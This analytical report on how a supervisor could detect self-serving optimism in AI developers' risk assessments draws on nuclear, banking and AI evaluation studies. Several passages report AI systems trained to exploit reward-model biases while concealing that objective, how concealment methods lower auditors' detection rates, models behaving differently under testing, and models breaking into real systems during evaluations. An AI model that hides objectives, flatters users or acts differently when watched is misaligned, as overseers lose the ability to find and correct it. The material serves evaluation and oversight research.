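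The six teams agreed much more on the order of the risks than on their size, and all of them ranked the rupture of a truck's tank last. The seventh team counted how many independent things had to go wrong to cause an accident, and ranked the same rupture among the most likely. AI developers could disagree in a similar way if some counted layers of safeguards and others estimated how often each layer would fail. A supervisor should therefore ask developers to rank several cases as well as estimate each one, since they could agree on the ranking even if their numbers differed greatly.

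### Checking predictions in a reactor simulator

ASSURANCE could measure disagreement but not error, because there were no real tank ruptures to check the estimates against. The International Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Empirical Study could measure both. Nuclear engineers use HRA to estimate how likely a control-room crew is to make a mistake in an emergency, and the study compared these estimates with what crews did in a full-scale simulator at Halden in Norway. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* identifies this comparison with data, rather than only between methods, as the study's most notable difference from earlier benchmarks.

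*The International HRA Empirical Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2014, describes a "blind" protocol in which 13 teams of analysts predicted how 14 licensed crews would handle simulated emergencies. The crews did not know which emergencies they would face. The simulator staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and the evaluators reviewed the predictions before learning how the crews had done. The emergencies were a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of the water that feeds the steam generators, each in an easy and a difficult version.

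The teams had detailed descriptions and strict definitions, but their estimates still varied widely. After the evaluators dropped the highest and lowest estimate for each task, the rest differed by up to about a hundredfold for the ruptured tube and slightly more than tenfold for the loss of water. As in ASSURANCE, no team was rating its own product, so a tenfold gap between two AI developers would not be surprising even if neither had a motive to be lenient.

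Many teams were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. All 14 crews identified and isolated the damaged generator in the easy version of the tube rupture, but seven did not in the difficult version, where some radiation indicators had failed. Several teams had assumed that written emergency procedures would guide the crews through. Others had noticed many of the problems that the crews later faced but had not raised their estimates accordingly. The NRC nevertheless found that no method was consistently more optimistic than the others, and a method could give one of the highest estimates for one task and one of the lowest for another. This suggests that a supervisor who judged developers from a single reference case could easily misidentify which one was too optimistic.

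The study also shows how much data an organiser needs to establish a true value. If 14 crews attempt a task and none fails, the 90% interval for the chance of failure still runs from 0.01% to 13%, so predictions of 0.1% and 10% would both be consistent with the data. By contrast, when seven of ten crews failed a task, the upper bound was only about twice the lower one. Predictions about rare events, such as catastrophic misuse of AI, are therefore very hard to check this way.

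### What AI companies have tried

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own internal tests on the other's publicly released models, and both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered (OpenAI, 2025, *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

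The companies found that Claude models did well at following a developer's instructions when users tried to override them, but refused as many as 70% of questions in tests of whether they would invent facts. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly in the simulated scenarios and that the other three OpenAI models were more willing to help with misuse. These findings are about the models, and the companies did not estimate the same risk for the same model, so there is no spread of risk judgments to calculate.

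OpenAI also warned that the comparisons were not exact. In one test, it replayed conversations that its staff had designed to exploit weaknesses in particular OpenAI models. Claude models did better than o3, which was unsurprising because Claude might have had different weaknesses. In another test, Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. A common exercise would need a test set that doesn't favour one company and a person who checks the grading. Anthropic's researchers were similarly cautious. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* quotes them as calling the science of alignment evaluations "new and far from mature".

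Anthropic's blind audit of 2025 came closer to a real proficiency test because the organisers knew the right answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the audit. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then studied the model's behaviour, internal workings and training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data, so the result may reflect access more than skill.

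Human auditors can't repeat such a game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) adds that human auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough of them for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. Anthropic's researchers therefore gave the same game to AI agents. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, and a system that combined the findings of many agents solved it 42% of the time.

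AuditBench extends this approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an AI investigator's success depended heavily on how they had trained the model. When they planted a behaviour by training on documents that described it, and used the weaker of two methods to stop the model disclosing it, the investigator found it 51% of the time on average. When they trained on example conversations and used the stronger method, the rate fell to 22%. The investigator was a fairly small model from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Even so, an organiser can make developers look competent or careless by choosing how to hide the behaviour. The organiser should therefore include several levels of difficulty and compare developers only on the same models.

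Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than problems that arise in ordinary training. Auditors sometimes find a fault that was already in the original model, and a strict marking scheme would count this correct finding as a mistake.

### Old models and known answers

The best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, which makes them less useful as reference cases. If a model is far below every developer's thresholds, all the developers will report that it hasn't crossed them, and the supervisor won't learn how they judge models near a threshold, which are the ones that matter most.

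This rules out some open-weight models, but not the whole exercise. Developers can already run each other's models through commercial interfaces. In a summer 2026 study of harmful behaviour by AI agents, Anthropic (2026) ran the same simulations on models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. A supervisor could ask developers to assess a rival's model this way, or it could get a file of results on a frontier model from one developer, remove the company's name and give the file to the others. It could also ask for numerical estimates, because these can differ even when every verdict is the same.

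Reference models also age quickly. By the time OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of their 2025 exercise, OpenAI had released GPT-5, so the OpenAI models in the study were already out of date. Developers can also learn the usual answer from published results, so each round needs at least one unfamiliar case. An organiser can use AuditBench's training methods but would have to make new models in private, because AuditBench's own are public.

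An old case can still help show whether a developer's standards have changed. Suppose a developer assesses the same file in 2027 and again in 2028. If the second assessment is more relaxed, the difference can't come from the model, which hasn't changed. The developer may have learned something or revised its framework, but it would have to explain which. This would give a supervisor some protection against thresholds that shift slightly with each release.

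### Behaving well for the examiner

A developer that knows it is taking part in an examination may assign its best staff, run more tests and interpret the results more cautiously than usual. Food laboratories have the same incentive to take extra care when they recognise a proficiency sample. A supervisor can't easily limit the extra caution, but it can limit the extra effort by setting the elicitation budget at roughly what the developer spent on its last release and asking for a record of the hours.

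In the Basel exercise, banks ran the imaginary portfolios through the same kind of risk model they used for their own holdings, so a model that underestimated risk would tend to do so for both. A developer's staff make a fresh judgment about each AI model. They could be strict about a reference model, which wouldn't hurt them, but lenient about their own to avoid delaying a product. If the reference model belongs to a competitor, they might even benefit from exaggerating its danger. Removing the models' names would help, although an experienced tester may recognise a model from its style.

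A good result on a reference case shows only that a developer can assess risk carefully when it is trying to impress the supervisor. A poor result is more informative, because the developer did badly despite trying. To learn how the developer usually assesses risk, the supervisor would have to compare the developer's answers on reference cases with its assessments of its own models.

The model may also behave differently when someone is testing it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute describes this problem and a tool the institute built to make tests look more like real use. If one developer uses a realistic simulation and another uses an obviously artificial one, they may see different behaviour from the same model. This is a good reason for the developers to retest the model with common tools after using their own.

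### Safeguards the reference case leaves out

A reference model comes without the developer's own safeguards, so a company with excellent monitoring might reasonably object that the exercise leaves out its main strength.

A developer could apply some of its safeguards to the reference model. Its classifiers are separate from its own model, so it could put them around the reference model and estimate the risk with and without them. The difference would show how much the developer thinks its classifiers reduce the risk, and the organiser could then attack them to test that estimate. But a developer can't easily transfer the refusals it has trained into its own model, and it can't transfer its systems for catching abusive customers or securing its internal agents at all. To assess these, a supervisor would need an outside assessor with access to the company. A reference case is therefore much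 better suited to comparing judgments about capability than about safeguards.

### A pilot that could settle the question

A government institute could test most of these doubts with five developers and a few months of work. OpenAI has said that independent evaluators such as the American and British institutes could be particularly useful for standardising this kind of testing.

The organiser would start with one recent open-weight model, which each developer would test first with its own tools and then with a common set. It would also send each developer six files of results about unnamed models, some near a threshold, with the same scenario and safeguards in every file. One model would appear in two of the files, with the evidence in a different order. Within each company, two groups of employees would judge the files separately and submit sealed answers with written reasons. Using two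 groups would show whether teams get the same result from one method, which the NRC study could not test because that would have required several teams for each method.

The organiser would also provide three private models, two with a concealed ability and one with nothing hidden. The model with nothing hidden would expose developers that reported a concealed ability in every model. Finally, developers would predict the result of a trial before the organiser ran it. For example, the organiser might ask 50 novices to complete a harmless laboratory task with a model's help. The task should be easy enough for a fair share of them to finish, because a trial with no successes would hardly distinguish between the predictions. If 20 succeeded, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 26% to 54%, which is wide but would still exclude a prediction of 5%.

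The organiser should decide in advance what would count as failure. If the two groups inside each company disagree with each other as much as the companies do, the supervisor has no basis for singling out a company and should work on clearer scenarios first. If the companies differ widely on the open-weight model but agree on the files, common testing rules would probably achieve more than questioning outliers. The case for questioning a particular developer would be strongest if both of its groups gave low estimates across several files, their reasons didn't explain the gap, and the trial result was well above their prediction.

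## Whether optimism can be told apart from a difference in method

A developer that consistently gives low risk estimates may be protecting its interests, or its method may produce low numbers. A supervisor would see the same estimates either way. Economists have studied this problem in banks, which often lend jointly to one company under a single contract, known as a syndicated loan. Each bank separately estimates the company's probability of default (PD), so economists can compare the banks' estimates for the same loan.

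### What banks reported about the loans they shared

The strongest evidence that incentives distort these estimates comes from *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), a paper by two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They used data that American supervisors collect on loans of $20 million or more shared by several banks. From the second quarter of 2010 to the third quarter of 2013, fifteen banks reported probabilities of default (PDs) on 14,870 credit facilities (loans and credit lines) to 7,569 borrowers.

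For each facility and quarter, Plosser and Santos took the median PD and measured how far each bank was from it. Some banks consistently reported higher or lower PDs than the median. One bank's PDs were on average 25% below it, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with lower Tier 1 ratios (core capital divided by risk-weighted assets, or RWA) tended to report lower PDs. On average, a bank whose ratio was one percentage point lower reported PDs about 0.07 percentage points lower, compared with a median PD of 0.7% in the sample. Banks with low ratios have the most to gain from low PDs, which reduce their RWA and so raise the ratio.

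Across whole loan portfolios, the difference between low-capital and high-capital banks reached about one percentage point. Estimates of how much this could reduce a bank's RWA are 33% in the working paper's introduction, 30% in its conclusion, and up to 20% in Plosser and Santos's slides on the same study. The abstract of the published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), confirms the direction of every main finding but gives no sizes, so the direction is more certain than the amount.

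Low capital and low PDs could go together for innocent reasons, and Plosser and Santos tested several. Low PDs mechanically raise a bank's capital ratio, which alone would produce the opposite pattern. Incompetent banks would make errors in both directions. A bold bank, however, might hold little capital and honestly see little risk. To allow for this, they compared each bank with itself over time. The link between capital and PDs shrank by about two-fifths but remained, so the same bank reported lower PDs when it had less capital, which a permanently bold attitude can't explain.

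Banks might also keep the loans they consider safe and leave the others to competitors. Plosser and Santos therefore looked separately at lead banks, which arrange the loan and have less choice about taking part. The link was stronger for these banks in the first quarter after a loan began.

The distortion was also largest where a bank would gain most from it or could most easily defend it. A bank's capital shortfall is measured here as how far its capital fell below the level predicted from its size, profitability and debt. For each percentage point of shortfall, the bank's estimated probabilities of default were about 0.15 points lower on the riskiest third of loans and only 0.02 points lower on the rest. They were about 0.08 points lower for private companies and 0.04 points lower for public ones, about which outsiders know more. The effect was also greater for loans that made up a large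 part of the bank's portfolio.

Finally, Plosser and Santos checked the PDs against the interest rates that banks charged. If a PD reflects what the bank knows about a borrower, it should help explain the loan's interest rate. PDs explained interest rates less well at low-capital banks, which also charged more interest for each unit of risk they reported. This suggests that these banks knew about risks they had left out of their PDs. But only eight banks had enough loans for this test, and some results were only weakly significant.

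### Studies that found less bias

Other studies of shared loans found plenty of disagreement but little sign that capital pressure caused it. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) examined 659 loans that at least two of nine large American banks held in May 2011. The median gap between two banks' PDs for the same loan was 0.17 percentage points, nearly half the median PD of 0.36%, and more than a tenth of the gaps exceeded one percentage point. Yet of the eight banks compared with the median bank, only three set systematically higher or lower PDs.

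Banks differed much more consistently on loss given default. Seven of the eight differed significantly from the median bank, and the bank with the highest estimates would have needed about twice as much capital as the bank with the lowest for the same loans. Banks recover bad debts in different ways, so some of the variation was probably legitimate. A bank trying to minimise its capital would have reason to lower both its PDs and its loss estimates, but banks with low PDs were hardly more likely than others to have low loss estimates.

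Firestone and Rezende's results don't contradict those of Plosser and Santos, who had more banks and about 150,000 observations. Firestone and Rezende had data from a single date and did not test whether banks' estimates followed their capital. A small lean is hard to find in individual loans. Berg and Koziol (2017), in *An analysis of the consistency of banks' internal ratings*, studied 40 German banks and 17,000 corporate borrowers and found that stable differences between banks explained only 5% of the variation in probabilities of default (PDs). In Plosser and Santos's data, stable differences between banks and changes over time also explained about 5% of the variation in how far individual PDs were from the median. But when they averaged these distances over each bank's portfolio, a similar calculation that also included capital explained 78%. Averaging cancels out random disagreements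 and leaves a consistent lean, which is another reason to give developers many reference cases.

The most serious challenge comes from newer data in *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2026), which used reports that large American banks filed for the Federal Reserve's stress tests between late 2014 and mid-2025. For a typical syndicated loan, the highest probability of default (PD) that a bank reported was 0.51 percentage points above the lowest, a gap almost as large as the median PD. But banks close to their minimum capital requirement did not report lower PDs on average.

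Jin and colleagues also estimated how each bank turned facts about a borrower, such as its profits and debts, into a PD. In the transport industry, the weight on profitability differed about fourfold between banks. Each bank's weights were very stable over time, partly because each estimate used three years of data and overlapped heavily with the previous one. These weights are the clearest measurement of a method effect, a stable difference that comes from how an assessor measures and reasons. Banks with plenty of capital departed further from their usual method than banks short of capital did, which is the opposite of what one might expect if banks short of capital were hiding risk.

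This is good evidence that honest differences in method are large, but the study can't rule out bias, as its authors acknowledge. They estimated each bank's method from the PDs it had reported, so if a bank had understated all its PDs for years, they would have counted the understatement as part of its method.

The two studies may also disagree because they cover different years and measure capital pressure differently. Jin and colleagues point out that the Federal Reserve can make a bank with biased estimates of default probability set aside more money for losses or restrict its dividends. Banks may therefore have become more careful. An AI supervisor should check for incentive effects under current rules rather than assume that every developer under pressure will understate its risks.

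### Four signs of optimism

The banking studies suggest four signs of self-serving optimism: it follows the assessor's incentives, grows with the assessor's discretion, makes estimates less informative, and remains when everyone uses the same methods. The table turns these signs into measures for AI developers. In the table, "gap" means the difference between a developer's estimate and an outside assessor's.

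| Sign | Evidence from banks | Possible measure for a developer | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the incentive | The same bank reported lower PDs when it had less capital (Plosser and Santos) | Whether the gap widens when a release is imminent or a model is near a threshold | Hurried testing may miss some of the model's abilities |
| Grows with discretion | The link to capital was about twice as strong for private borrowers (Plosser and Santos) | Whether the gap is wider on expert judgments than on tests with fixed scoring | Weak evidence produces more honest disagreement |
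| Contains less information | Low-capital banks' PDs explained loan prices less well (Plosser and Santos) | Whether internal security spending matches the stated risk | The company may be protecting trade secrets |
| Remains after methods are aligned | Common settings removed only about a third of the spread in the Basel exercise | Whether the gap remains when everyone judges the same test results | Teams may interpret weak evidence differently |

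The incentive is easiest to observe just before a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or approve a model early to meet a deadline. A supervisor could record the planned release date when testing starts and count the days left when the developer reaches its judgment. The supervisor should use the outside assessor's estimate of how close the model is to a threshold, because an optimistic developer would understate this too. The stakes also differ between companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some frameworks provide for deleting a model's weights if the risk is too high, while others provide only for pausing development. A developer has more reason to judge that its model is below a threshold if crossing it could mean destroying the model.

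Discretion alone widens honest disagreement, so the supervisor should look at the direction of the differences as well as their size. If a developer's estimates on loosely defined questions are sometimes 4 points above the assessor's and sometimes 4 points below, that is what one would expect from weak evidence. If the estimates are almost always 4 points below, and the two agree closely on tests with fixed scoring, optimism becomes more likely. Even then, the pattern may not appear in every sample. Firestone and Rezende found more systematic differences in PDs for rated public companies than for other borrowers, although their sample had fewer loans to the other borrowers.

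To find information that a developer has left out, the supervisor could compare the developer's statements with decisions that cost it money. Gaul, Jones and colleagues (2025) found in *Internal Loan Ratings, Supervision, and Procyclical Leverage* that loans with higher initial interest rates later suffered larger downgrades. The banks had apparently charged for risks that they hadn't included in their ratings. However, about 87% of the ratings were in the best of five grades, and a riskier loan in that grade is more likely to be downgraded later even if the bank rated it honestly.

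An AI developer might describe five successive models as equally low-risk while spending several times as much to stop its own staff from misusing the latest one. That would justify questions, but the company may also have grown or become more worried about theft. Costly decisions can also measure something different from the stated risk. *Predicting Credit Deterioration* (Kärnä and Östling Svensson, 2025) found that lending rates were more useful for predicting severe credit trouble than moderate trouble, and that probabilities of default reflected accounting conventions as well as risk. Comparing a developer's public statement with its internal documents is a more direct check. METR did this and found that Anthropic's private estimate of its research speed-up was closer to the threshold than its public wording suggested.

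The fourth sign can suggest optimism but cannot rule it out. A low estimate that persists on shared evidence is suspicious, but even if the difference disappears, the developer may have chosen weak elicitation because it gave low scores. The supervisor should therefore ask when the developer adopted the method and whether it tried any others. A method adopted shortly before a close decision would be more suspicious than one the developer had used for years.

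### Subtracting the method effect

A supervisor can combine a reference case with an outside assessment to estimate how much of a low answer comes from incentives. As a simplification, suppose that every risk estimate has four parts:

report = true risk + method effect + incentive effect + noise

On a developer's own model, all four parts are present. On a reference model in which it has no commercial interest, the incentive effect should be zero. Nobody knows the true risk of either model, but an outside assessor can estimate both. The supervisor subtracts the assessor's estimate from the developer's to get a gap for each model, and then calculates:

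incentive effect ≈ gap on own model − gap on reference model

The difference in method affects both gaps, so subtracting one gap from the other cancels it out. If the assessor is equally strict with both models, that strictness cancels out too.

In the invented example below, the numbers are the percentage points that a model adds to a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task. The assessor always estimates 1 point too high, and there is no noise. The supervisor sees only the last three columns.

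| Developer and model | True risk | Method effect | Incentive effect | Developer's report | Assessor's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reference model | 5 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| A, own model | 9 | −1 | −3 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| B, reference model | 5 | −4 | 0 | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| B, own model | 9 | −4 | 0 | 5 | 10 | −5 |

Both developers report 5 for their own models, and the assessor estimates 10 for both. They would therefore look equally optimistic from the outside assessment alone, while the reference case alone would suggest that B is the optimistic one. Subtracting the gaps gives −3 for A and 0 for B, which correctly identifies A as the developer whose estimate changes with its interests. B's method still underestimates risk by 4 points and needs to be improved.

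Calza, Hey and colleagues (2021) applied similar reasoning to European banks in *Corporate loans, banks’ internal risk estimates and central bank collateral*. They compared banks' ratings of companies with central banks' ratings of the same companies. The banks were more cautious overall, but significantly less cautious about loans they used as collateral to borrow from the central banks, especially large loans. A comparison of averages would have missed this. The banks' need for cash partly explained the difference, but their capital did not, so an AI supervisor should test more than one possible incentive.

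### Where the subtraction can go wrong

The calculation assumes that a developer's method shifts the estimates for both models by the same number of points. Suppose the method halves every risk estimate, the assessor is exactly right, and incentives have no effect. If the reference model adds 4 points of risk and the developer's own model adds 10, the developer reports 2 and 5. The gaps from the assessor's estimates are −2 and −5, so the subtraction wrongly gives an incentive effect of −3. This could easily happen when the reference model is an open-weight model less capable than the developer's own. The supervisor could detect the problem by using several reference models of different strengths. If the developer reports about half of the assessor's estimate every time, ratios would be more suitable than differences.

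AI developers' methods may also be less stable than banks'. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a lack of consensus on how to keep capability assessments valid and reproducible as AI systems change. If a developer redesigns its tests for each new model, an old reference case is weak evidence about its current method. The developer should therefore assess the reference model and its own model at about the same time, using the same staff and procedures.

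A developer also knows its own model better than anyone else's. Jin and colleagues found that banks reported lower PDs for companies they had lent to for longer, which they attribute to private knowledge of the borrower. A developer might have good reasons to worry less about a model it has studied for months, and the subtraction would count this as an incentive effect. To allow for this, the supervisor could add a second reference case, a research model that the developer built but doesn't plan to release. The developer would know both models well but have a commercial interest in only one of the judgments.

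Developer A could try to manipulate the result by lowering its reference estimate by the same 3 points, from 4 to 1. Both gaps would then be −5, and A would look exactly like B. But A would also become an outlier on the reference case, and the organiser could show that its estimate was too low by running a trial with real novices. If A instead exaggerated the danger of a competitor's model, reporting 6 for the reference model, its gap there would be 0 and its apparent incentive effect would grow to −5.

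A could more easily mislead the assessor. If A withheld its most alarming results and the assessor estimated 7 for A's model instead of 10, the gap would shrink to −2 and the incentive effect would seem to vanish. A developer could also adopt a lenient method permanently, and its effect would cancel out of the calculation as an honest difference in method would. The supervisor would have to detect this by checking the method's accuracy on cases with known answers.

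Random error could look like optimism or pessimism even if everyone is honest. The subtraction uses four estimates. If their errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 point, the result has a standard deviation of 2. Developer A's effect of −3 would then be only 1.5 standard deviations from zero, and chance alone would produce an effect at least that large in either direction about 13% of the time. Averaging the results from four separate pairs of models would reduce the standard deviation to 1 and make an effect of −3 much more convincing.

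### What five developers can show

A supervisor could also check whether the developers under the most pressure are generally the most optimistic. It could rank Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI by pressure, for example by how soon each plans to release its model, and again by estimated incentive effect. If the two rankings matched perfectly, that would seem like strong evidence.

Five developers can be ranked in 120 different orders. One matches the pressure ranking exactly and one reverses it exactly, so the probability of getting a result this extreme by chance is 2 in 120, or 1.7%. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this probability is below 5%. If two neighbouring developers swap places, the probability rises to 10 in 120, or 8.3%, so only a perfect ranking would be significant. If one company refused to take part, even a perfect ranking of the other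 four would have a probability of 8.3%, and the supervisor could never get a significant result.

The supervisor could decide in advance to look only for more optimism under more pressure. A ranking with one swap would then still be significant, at 4.2%, but this test is only slightly more forgiving. Either test could easily miss a real effect, so a non-significant result from five developers would not rule out such optimism in the industry.

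Repeating the exercise helps if the pressure on each developer changes between rounds. Suppose two independent rounds each produce a ranking with one pair of neighbours swapped. Neither would be significant alone in the two-sided test, but the probability of two rounds matching at least this well overall, in the same direction, is only about 0.4% by chance. But if the same company is under the most pressure and gives the lowest estimates every time, more rounds would confirm that it is different without showing whether the cause was pressure or its method.

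It would be better to compare each developer with itself, as Plosser and Santos did with banks. In each comparison, the supervisor would check whether the gap between the developer's estimate and the outside estimate was wider for a model close to release than for one under less pressure. With one comparison per developer, even if all five were more optimistic under pressure, the two-sided probability of such a result by chance would be 6.3%. With four independent comparisons per developer, 20 in all, only 15 would need to go the same way to bring that probability below 5%.

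Those 20 comparisons would need 40 outside assessments. If each were as large as METR's October assessment of Anthropic, all 40 would take one person more than 20 years. The supervisor would have to use smaller assessments or spread the work over several years, during which developers might change their methods.

An AI supervisor with limited staff could learn more by choosing at random which judgments to examine closely. American bank supervisors already select some shared loans this way. Gaul and colleagues found that banks had rated the randomly chosen loans no differently from the others beforehand, but that examiners then moved the chosen loans an average of about 0.05 of a grade towards higher risk. Because the selection was random, the examination must have caused the change. An AI supervisor could similarly check whether close review raises developers' risk estimates more often than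 it lowers them. Reviewers who expect optimism may find it where there is none, so they should also review some judgments about reference models, without being told which developers had a commercial interest in the answer.

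## Whether comparison can reveal an error that all developers share

A supervisor needs an estimate from outside the industry to distinguish the effects of a developer's method from those of its incentives. If outside assessors are scarce, the supervisor might use the median of the developers' own answers, but this would not reveal an error that all the developers make in the same direction.

### Why the error cancels

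Suppose a novice with a reference model's help has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task, but five developers put the chance at about 1%. Each report has three parts:

report = true risk + shared error + individual error

The median contains the same true risk and shared error as every other report. When the supervisor subtracts the median from a developer's report, both cancel out and only a difference between individual errors remains.

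| Developer | Report | Distance from median | Error if the true risk is 5% | Error if the true risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8% | −0.2 | −4.2 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.9% | −0.1 | −4.1 | −0.1 |
| C | 1.0% | 0 | −4.0 | 0 |
| D | 1.1% | +0.1 | −3.9 | +0.1 |
| E | 1.2% | +0.2 | −3.8 | +0.2 |

The reports are the same whether the developers are nearly right or about 4 points too low, so the supervisor cannot distinguish the two cases with any statistic calculated from them. The agreement even looks reassuring, because the interquartile dispersion is 10%, lower than the 14% average for European banks' value at risk in 2025. If developer A discovered the mistake and reported 5%, it would be the obvious outlier and the supervisor would question it first, even without any pressure to herd.

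Agreement among developers is good evidence only if their errors are independent. If any two developers' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n equally accurate estimates is as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, five developers are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to only 1.25. The same correlation would also make the typical spread between their answers less than half what it would be if their errors were independent, so their average would seem more certain even though it provided less information.

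Comparison can, however, reveal optimism that each developer has only about its own model. Suppose all five developers assess all five models, and each is lenient about its own model but honest about the others. Each developer's risk estimate for its own model will then be lower than its competitors' estimates for it. The reports would show the supervisor that ownership affected the estimates, but not whether owners were too lenient or competitors too harsh. If all the developers overlooked the same danger, or all wanted AI in general to look safe, their estimates would agree on every model and comparison wouldn't reveal the error.

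### German loans before and after the rules changed

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) found an error that German banks shared by comparing estimates of default risk that affected capital requirements with estimates that didn't, then checking both against actual defaults. They studied the introduction of new capital rules in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 chose to use internal models. Supervisors approved these models one loan portfolio at a time, over up to five years, so the same bank could have some loans under its internal model and others under the standard approach. The bank estimated a probability of default (PD) for both groups, but the PD determined the capital requirement only for loans under the internal model.

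The table shows averages for the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

| | Standard approach | Internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated PD | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Interest rate, for loans where it could be inferred | 7.9% | 8.8% |

Loans under internal models had lower estimated probabilities of default (PDs) but defaulted more often. These loans might have gone to different borrowers than the other loans, so Behn and colleagues compared PDs for the same company in the same year. The PDs were 22–29% lower when the loan was under an internal model. The banks also charged more for these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. If the banks had calculated capital from actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion for the unsecured part of their internal-model loans, an increase of 76%.

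Comparing banks with the median of their peers could not have revealed the error that the German study found. If every bank lowers its estimated probabilities of default (PDs) when they start to affect capital requirements, the median falls too. Plosser and Santos compared American banks with a median, so they could show that some banks understated risk more than others, but not that the median itself was too low. The German study also had data on loans for which a low PD brought no reward, and a record of which borrowers defaulted.

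A supervisor looking for sudden revisions would have missed the problem too, because banks did not significantly lower the PDs of existing loans when those loans moved to an internal model. The error came mainly from new lending. Behn and colleagues compared internal-model loans made in the year after the reform with those made in the year before. By 2010, the PDs on the newer loans understated defaults by about one percentage point more. Loans under the standard approach showed no such difference.

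Behn and colleagues think the most natural explanation is that banks used their discretion to reduce capital, though they don't allege outright fraud. They also consider an innocent explanation. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model may win the loan, so the loans that banks make will tend to have PDs that are too low. The higher interest rates suggest that this isn't the whole explanation.

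An AI regulator could copy part of this design by introducing consequences in stages. It might require stronger safeguards for cyber risk in the first year and for biological risk in the second, but collect estimates of both from the start. If all the developers' cyber estimates fell relative to outside estimates when the cyber rule took effect, while their biology estimates did not, the rule would be a likely cause. But the comparison would not reveal an error unrelated to incentives, because that error would affect both areas. The German study could also have detected that kind of error, because it had thousands of defaults to check against.

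### A shared assumption about house prices

Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts who disagreed about mortgage risk still reached the same optimistic conclusion. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2011) read reports from 2004 to 2006 by analysts at five large banks, including J.P. Morgan and Lehman Brothers, along with publications by rating agencies. The analysts had detailed data on individual loans, but it included almost no sustained falls in house prices. Before 1998, lenders had made hardly any subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit histories.

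In August 2005, one bank's analysts considered a "meltdown" in which house prices fell by 5% a year for three years. They predicted that mortgage pools would then lose 17.1% of their value, close to the later estimates of 17–22% for similar pools. But they gave the meltdown a probability of only 5%, and prices went on to fall slightly faster than in that scenario. One crash can't prove that 5% was wrong. However, most of the analysts whose reports Gerardi and colleagues read thought a large nationwide fall was practically impossible.

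Comparing their loss estimates would have drawn attention to a different problem. The rating agency Standard & Poor's predicted losses of 5.8% if house prices fell by 30% in half the country and 10% in the rest. Analysts at another bank calculated losses more than twice as high for the same scenario and said that the agency greatly understated the risk. Yet both were optimistic about subprime mortgages. The agency thought a fall in prices would do little damage, and the bank thought a fall was unlikely. A supervisor who corrected the agency's loss estimate would have left the shared assumption about prices in place.

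The industry's record up to then contained no warning either. By the end of 2004, Standard & Poor's had downgraded only 0.5% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA, its safest grade. Standard & Poor's later downgraded 27%, by value, of the American mortgage securities from 2005–07 that it had originally rated AAA (Heitfield 2017). The analysts could have learned more from a place where house prices had already fallen. Gerardi and colleagues suggest Massachusetts in the early 1990s, where property records would have allowed a more precise estimate of how many borrowers would lose their homes.

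### Where AI developers could go wrong together

AI developers could share an error because they use the same outside testers. Irregular, which runs cybersecurity evaluations, was behind tests in which models from several developers broke into real computer systems. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) quotes Irregular's spokesperson, who called the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test machines with internet access, although the models had been told they had none. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) also lists Google among the affected developers.

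These incidents show how one supplier's mistake can reach four companies, though they don't show that any developer underestimated a risk. If Irregular's grading software had rejected attacks that worked, all four could have understated their models' cyber ability. A supervisor might then have mistaken the four matching results for independent confirmation. A poor answer format could also lead every developer to the same error. If they had all used the easier virology test, they would all have missed o3's improvement.

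Developers also face the same limits in elicitation. A company has a few weeks to test a model before release, while users have months to find better prompts and tools. If no developer has found a technique that draws out a dangerous ability, all of them will report that the ability is absent. Employees who change companies can spread such gaps. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example, and people who learned to test models at one company may bring the same assumptions about attackers to the next.

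Commercial rivalry pushes all developers at once towards an early release. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also suspects that young industries with many venture-backed companies tend to attract overconfident founders. If people who consider AI very dangerous are less likely to start or join an AI company, then the staff who judge its risks will be more optimistic than average even before anyone pressures them.

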